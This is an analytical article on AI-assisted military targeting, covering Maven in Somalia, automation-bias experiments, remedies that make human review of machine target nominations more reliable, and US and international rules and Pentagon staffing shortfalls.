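Single cases cannot show whether a system makes errors more or less common. Airwars and The Intercept examined that question for Somalia in an analysis published on 18 November 2026. American special forces began using Maven there, at Baledogle airbase, in December 2017. Shabibi compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's introduction with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths per strike in the table were calculated by dividing deaths by strikes.

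| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

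The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to slightly more than one in five (about 32 of 153), but the rise could be due to chance. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still appear roughly one time in four. The data are consistent with a real increase in risk but don't establish one.

The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. Afterwards the standard was looser, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. The looser rules applied for about eight of the 24 months before Maven arrived and for all 24 months after. The forces also used more private contractors. The Intercept (2019) reported that attacks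 at least tripled under Trump. It linked mistakes to the looser rules of engagement and did not mention Maven as the cause.

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. Suppose looser rules alone would have raised deaths from 0.39 to 0.60 per strike, but Maven helped crews avoid some civilians and brought the figure down to 0.52. The table would look the same as it does now, even though Maven had saved lives. It would also look the same if the rules had made no difference and Maven had caused the whole increase.

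To separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, an analyst could compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The analyst could also look at a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven arrived later. Both methods need a list of the strikes that used Maven, which the Pentagon keeps classified.

Even with a perfect comparison, it would make little sense to divide the deaths between policy and software when each increased the effect of the other. If Maven found more targets and forces therefore carried out more strikes, the deaths in those extra strikes are partly an effect of the software, even if it identified every target correctly. But a commander also had to want those strikes, and the looser rules had to permit them.

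The counts are uncertain. Airwars records strikes that local reports attribute to the United States, and several forces operate in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls the data an important source but warns that the crowded battlefield makes it hard to infer who carried out a strike. Better local reporting in the later years could also have raised the death count.

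The official figures are not a usable substitute. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of attacks, although its own documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The two were a woman and a child killed in an airstrike on 1 April 2018. The command announced their deaths a year later, saying it had discovered them in a review prompted by the rise in strikes and by interest from Amnesty International and Congress (U.S. Africa Command, 2019).

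A Pentagon investigation of that strike, published by The Intercept, found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. If that is right, the procedures allowed the mistake. The strike came four months after Maven arrived, but the timing alone is not evidence that Maven played a part in it.

Bot Mutiny cites Manson's report that early Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. If US forces tolerated more mistakes there, they may also have kept poorer records of them.

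Shabibi stresses the lack of evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair answer to people who claim it did. The Somalia data do not show that it increased harm either, and the article itself says the Pentagon's secrecy makes significant conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible".

### Why the cases cannot be counted

The Patriot shootdowns show that people can make fatal mistakes by trusting a machine. The crew of the USS Vincennes had correct data available but did not act on it. How often either kind of error happens is unknown, partly because wrongly rejected target nominations rarely come to light. If an officer declines to strike a real launcher, it drives away, and its next attack looks like any other enemy attack.

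Public registers of incidents can include disputed claims and miss relevant cases. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* lists two civilian deaths at Barisha based on one press article, although the military disputes the claim. A register may also miss every case in which nobody revealed that software was involved. Manson's book disclosed Maven's part in the Barisha strike seven years after the attack, so any earlier count of strikes involving AI would have left it out.

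Calculating how often reviewers miss errors also requires the total number of wrong nominations they saw. Suppose outsiders learn of five strikes in which reviewers accepted a wrong nomination. If reviewers saw 500 wrong nominations, they would have caught 99 per cent of them, but if they saw ten, they would have caught only half. To know which, someone would need the software's outputs and scores, the threshold in force that day, the time each reviewer took, which nominations they refused, and a later check of what each target really was.

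Armed forces have been able to keep part of such a record for decades. The Vincennes recorded its own data on tape, which allowed Fogarty's investigators to establish that Flight 655 was climbing. Almost 38 years after the shootdown, CENTCOM could not say whether an algorithm had helped choose the car that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was standing beside.

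## What makes human review more reliable, and what the rules require

A log recording the software behind each nomination could have settled the question about al-Rawi's death, but only afterwards. Other measures are meant to catch a wrong target before the strike. Researchers have tested most of them on doctors, students and people in simulated control rooms, but hardly any on officers who approve targets. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which measures help than to how much they would help in war. Several of these measures also make people reject more good advice.

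### Training

Training can warn reviewers about automation bias, or let them practise on software that makes mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested the warning in a flight simulation (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000). People who had learned about the bias made fewer errors of commission but no fewer errors of omission. An analyst with the same training might question a box the software drew around a water tanker but still overlook a minibus it left unmarked.

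Some evidence from industrial simulations supports having people practise with faulty software. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated control system with help from an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid's rare failures during practice checked its later advice more thoroughly, but the practice did not entirely remove the risk of relying on it too much.

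Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong machine suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. All of them could see the scans, so access to the evidence isn't enough when it is hard to read.

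Training doesn't lengthen reviews, but it takes staff away from other work. Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own course on cognitive bias and required it before deployment, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog. Red teams look for other ways to read a situation, which can help prevent mistaken identifications. The Army's first course after reviving red-team training lasted almost six weeks. Knowledge of a program's weak spots also goes out of date when engineers change the program.

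### Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's

Reviewers usually see the machine's label first. A force could reverse the order, so that the analyst looks at the covered truck and records "probably a water tanker" before seeing "rocket truck, 0.87". The analyst then has their own view to compare with the label, and a supervisor can see that the two disagree.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI advice with 199 people who used an AI system to make meals healthier. One version asked for the person's own answer before showing the advice, another made them wait for the advice, and another showed it only on request. Taken together, these versions reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people liked the most effective versions least.

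The closest professional evidence comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's did not lengthen the task, but it made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had already committed to.

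In targeting, this would add little time for a photographed truck but much more for a man whom the software rates from his phone records. An analyst in a hurry might enter "unsure" every time. Analysts would also know from the file's existence that something had drawn attention to the target. A force could hide this by mixing in files on objects that the software did not flag, but if these made up half the files, the workload would double.

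### Sources, dates and contrary evidence

An analyst who sees a confidence score of 0.95 beside "newest image: 2017" has a reason to order another image. A reviewer can read dates and sources in seconds if the software has kept them attached to each item.

Showing only the evidence for a target nomination can mislead the person reviewing it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of written reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. This supports adding a second column to the screen for evidence against the nomination, such as a food company's delivery schedule or a school's website.

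Reviewers may stop reading that column if it is usually irrelevant. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, but doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the warnings, according to *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006). Reviewers would probably disregard warnings at least as often if a program mentioned every school within two kilometres of every target.

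Following up contrary evidence takes longer than reading it. War on the Rocks warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Some of the searching can be automated. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence built a prototype AI assistant that analyses data on the civilian surroundings of an operation. The Intercept (2026) reports that it cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. That figure measures speed, not accuracy, and a faster assessment can still miss a civilian site such as a clinic.

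### Tested error rates instead of a bare score

A force could replace a confidence score such as "0.87" with a sentence such as "Of 60 trucks that the software labelled this way in this district since June, staff later confirmed 45." The reviewer would then know how often the software has been right in similar cases, which a raw score may not show. A small combat identification experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands supports this approach.

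A reviewer can read the sentence in a few seconds, but someone must first establish what the 60 trucks were, perhaps from ground reports or captured documents. The count may also be too small to be useful. If staff find three mistakes in 20 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from 3 to 38 per cent, but a reviewer who sees only "85 per cent correct" would not know how uncertain that figure is. The rate also needs to be dated, because it can be out of date within days if the enemy starts using decoys.

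### A second independent source

A reviewer who also has a reliable report from someone on the ground can catch the error when software misreads an image. A second source helps only if it could have contradicted the first, and a second program reading the same database could not have done so.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone in their flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems that the automation did not report. Both crew members were looking at the same instruments. A second analyst would probably add more by working from different data, without first seeing the first analyst's answer.

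Requiring a second source can take longer than any other remedy. That source may already be in the file, or a drone may need three hours to reach the area, and a mobile launcher will have left by then. Commanders can also drop the requirement when they want more targets, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender's ratings.

### Planted errors

For years, airport security has inserted images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage, then told screeners whether they caught the fakes. A targeting cell could similarly plant nominations it knows to be wrong, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

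Laboratory evidence supports the first purpose. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave people short periods of practice, with feedback, in which the objects they were looking for were common. This helped people keep finding the objects when they later became rare.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires many planted files. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could easily be 18 points higher or lower than 80 per cent. With 100 planted files, the margin is about eight points. A reviewer who checks 60 files a day, one in 100 of them planted, would need 167 days to see 100 planted files, but forty such reviewers would see that many between them in just over four days. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) similarly recommends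 pooling data to get a large enough sample. It also recommends using fake items that represent the real threats.

The second recommendation is harder to follow in targeting. If staff plant only obvious errors, such as tractors, reviewers will catch them but still approve schools whose files are ten years old. Outside exercises, the software also has to block every planted nomination after the reviewer's decision, so that an approved fake never reaches a pilot. Each planted nomination takes as long to review as a real one, so planting one in every 100 adds about 1 per cent to the work.

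### Minimum review times

A program could keep the "approve" button inactive for three minutes. This would prevent 20-second approvals, but the reviewer might not use the extra time to examine the case. The experiment with meals offers some support for a delay, because one of its three successful designs made people wait. However, its participants had no queue of other cases and faced no enemy about to fire.

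A fixed minimum review time is also a poor fit because some targets need far more checking than others. If an enemy missile team is about to fire, soldiers could die during the wait. A force could therefore allow exceptions and record each one. If half of all approvals turned out to be exceptions, a supervisor would know that the rule had stopped working. Requiring particular checks, such as opening the newest image and searching a public map, would address the errors at Minab more directly than requiring a number of minutes.

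### Logs and accountability

A log can help investigators later, and it can also make people more careful while they decide. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A commander who holds staff accountable mainly for the number of files they clear should not expect the same benefit.

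After a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks cites this review as an example of how armed forces learn. A similar review of a strike where software nominated the target would need a log of the model version, the data available at the time, the scores, the decisions and the reviewer's reasons.

Automatic logging adds almost no work for a reviewer, but writing reasons might take a minute per file, or nearly 17 hours for 1,000 files. Reviewers may also paste the same sentence into every file.

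### The cost in rejected targets

Most of these measures make reviewers more doubtful, including about some correct nominations. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The measures might reduce the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve from 80 to 40, but increase the number of correct targets they refuse from 18 to 90.

| | Wrong approvals prevented | Extra correct targets refused |
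|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 nominations wrong | 40 | 72 |
| 10 of 1,000 nominations wrong | 4 | 79 |

In the first row, the force gives up fewer than two true targets for each mistake it prevents. In the second row, where the software has improved but reviewers behave as before, the force gives up about 20 for each mistake. That might still be acceptable for attacks on homes, but it would be much harder to justify in air defence, where rejecting a correct warning can lead to the deaths of people the system is there to protect.

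The remedies differ in how selectively they make reviewers doubt nominations. General warnings about automation bias, and recording a first answer, give the reviewer no information about whether a particular nomination is wrong. An old date, a contradictory source or a poor record in the current district does give such information, so showing these to reviewers seems the better choice for a force that worries about algorithm aversion as much as about automation bias.

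Armed forces could also measure how often reviewers reject correct nominations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score if only wrong approvals counted. They could plant nominations they know to be correct alongside the wrong ones, and follow up a sample of the real nominations that reviewers rejected.

### What the rules cover

The most frequently cited American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and adequate training. These requirements overlap with several of the remedies, but the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. It covers an image-recognition model built into an armed drone, but generally not the same model when it marks trucks on an analyst's map, even if a pilot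 later bombs one of them.

Decision-support systems come under broader, weaker guidance. A 2021 Pentagon memo contains six tenets for "responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the tenets for Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). She said the department had signalled that staff should implement the memo, but that it was not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

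The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of "imperfect alignment". A minimum review time would be hard to reconcile with that view. Tested error rates and logs need not conflict with it, since they slow each review very little. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

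Internationally, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy deals with the problem most directly. Under one clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The wording is broad enough to include decision support. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. But it is not legally binding, and in experiments, training has done little to prevent errors of omission. Other clauses call for rigorous testing and for methods and data that defence personnel can audit. None sets a review time or calls for states to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

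The United Nations talks in Geneva concern weapons that attack on their own. Under a draft from May 2025, states were to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, which would allow almost any of the remedies. But the draft's scope was much narrower than the declaration's. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them, fall outside this description. A state might keep a system outside it by adding a human approval that lasts a few seconds.

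The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged states to preserve the draft's definition, which it called workable and essential.

On 21 November the states in the underlying weapons convention agreed at a conference to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Decisions require consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can prevent an agreement. The talks are unlikely to change how anyone reviews a machine's nominations for at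 least the next two years, but the duty to verify still applies, whatever software a force uses.

### Whether the Pentagon has the staff

Many of the remedies need people to write courses, test software and maintain data. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General reported on the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had not fully completed any of them by the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish.

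Slow hiring and weak oversight explain some of the delay, but some of the progress was also reversed. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to abolish or shrink the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, yet commands and offices acted as if the cuts were coming. The centre lost many of its staff and leaders. The Army stopped funding a data platform, due on 1 October 2025, that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. It also stopped funding instructors for red-team training. The plan's steering committee met seven times in two years, but as of September 2025 it had not met since December 2024.

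Some of the gaps the inspector general found match the remedies closely. Commands needed standard training on cognitive bias and common standards for positive identification, because most commands had not carried out strikes recently and had to write much of their own guidance. The plan had also told the Joint Staff to standardise the words for degrees of certainty, but the inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work met that aim. If "probable" means 60 per cent in one headquarters and 85 per cent in another, a reviewer who receives a file from elsewhere cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

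The Joint Staff disputed several findings, saying that it already shared training on cognitive bias and that the department was still meeting its legal duties. The policy chief disagreed that the Pentagon needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law. The inspector general was not persuaded and left its recommendations open. Command officials also raised a military concern, that misidentified targets waste munitions.

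The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 describes a similar shortage in the office that promotes responsible AI. In February, three of its ten authorised posts were filled, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. A working council where different parts of the department could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The GAO recommended a charter for the council, which still has none, and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

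The GAO also surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most projects had taken at least initial steps towards oversight and the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Some projects were at an early stage, so part of this uncertainty may be harmless. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest.

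Without monitoring after deployment, nobody can give a reviewer an error rate for current conditions. Independent testing before deployment has shrunk too. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing has since partly recovered.
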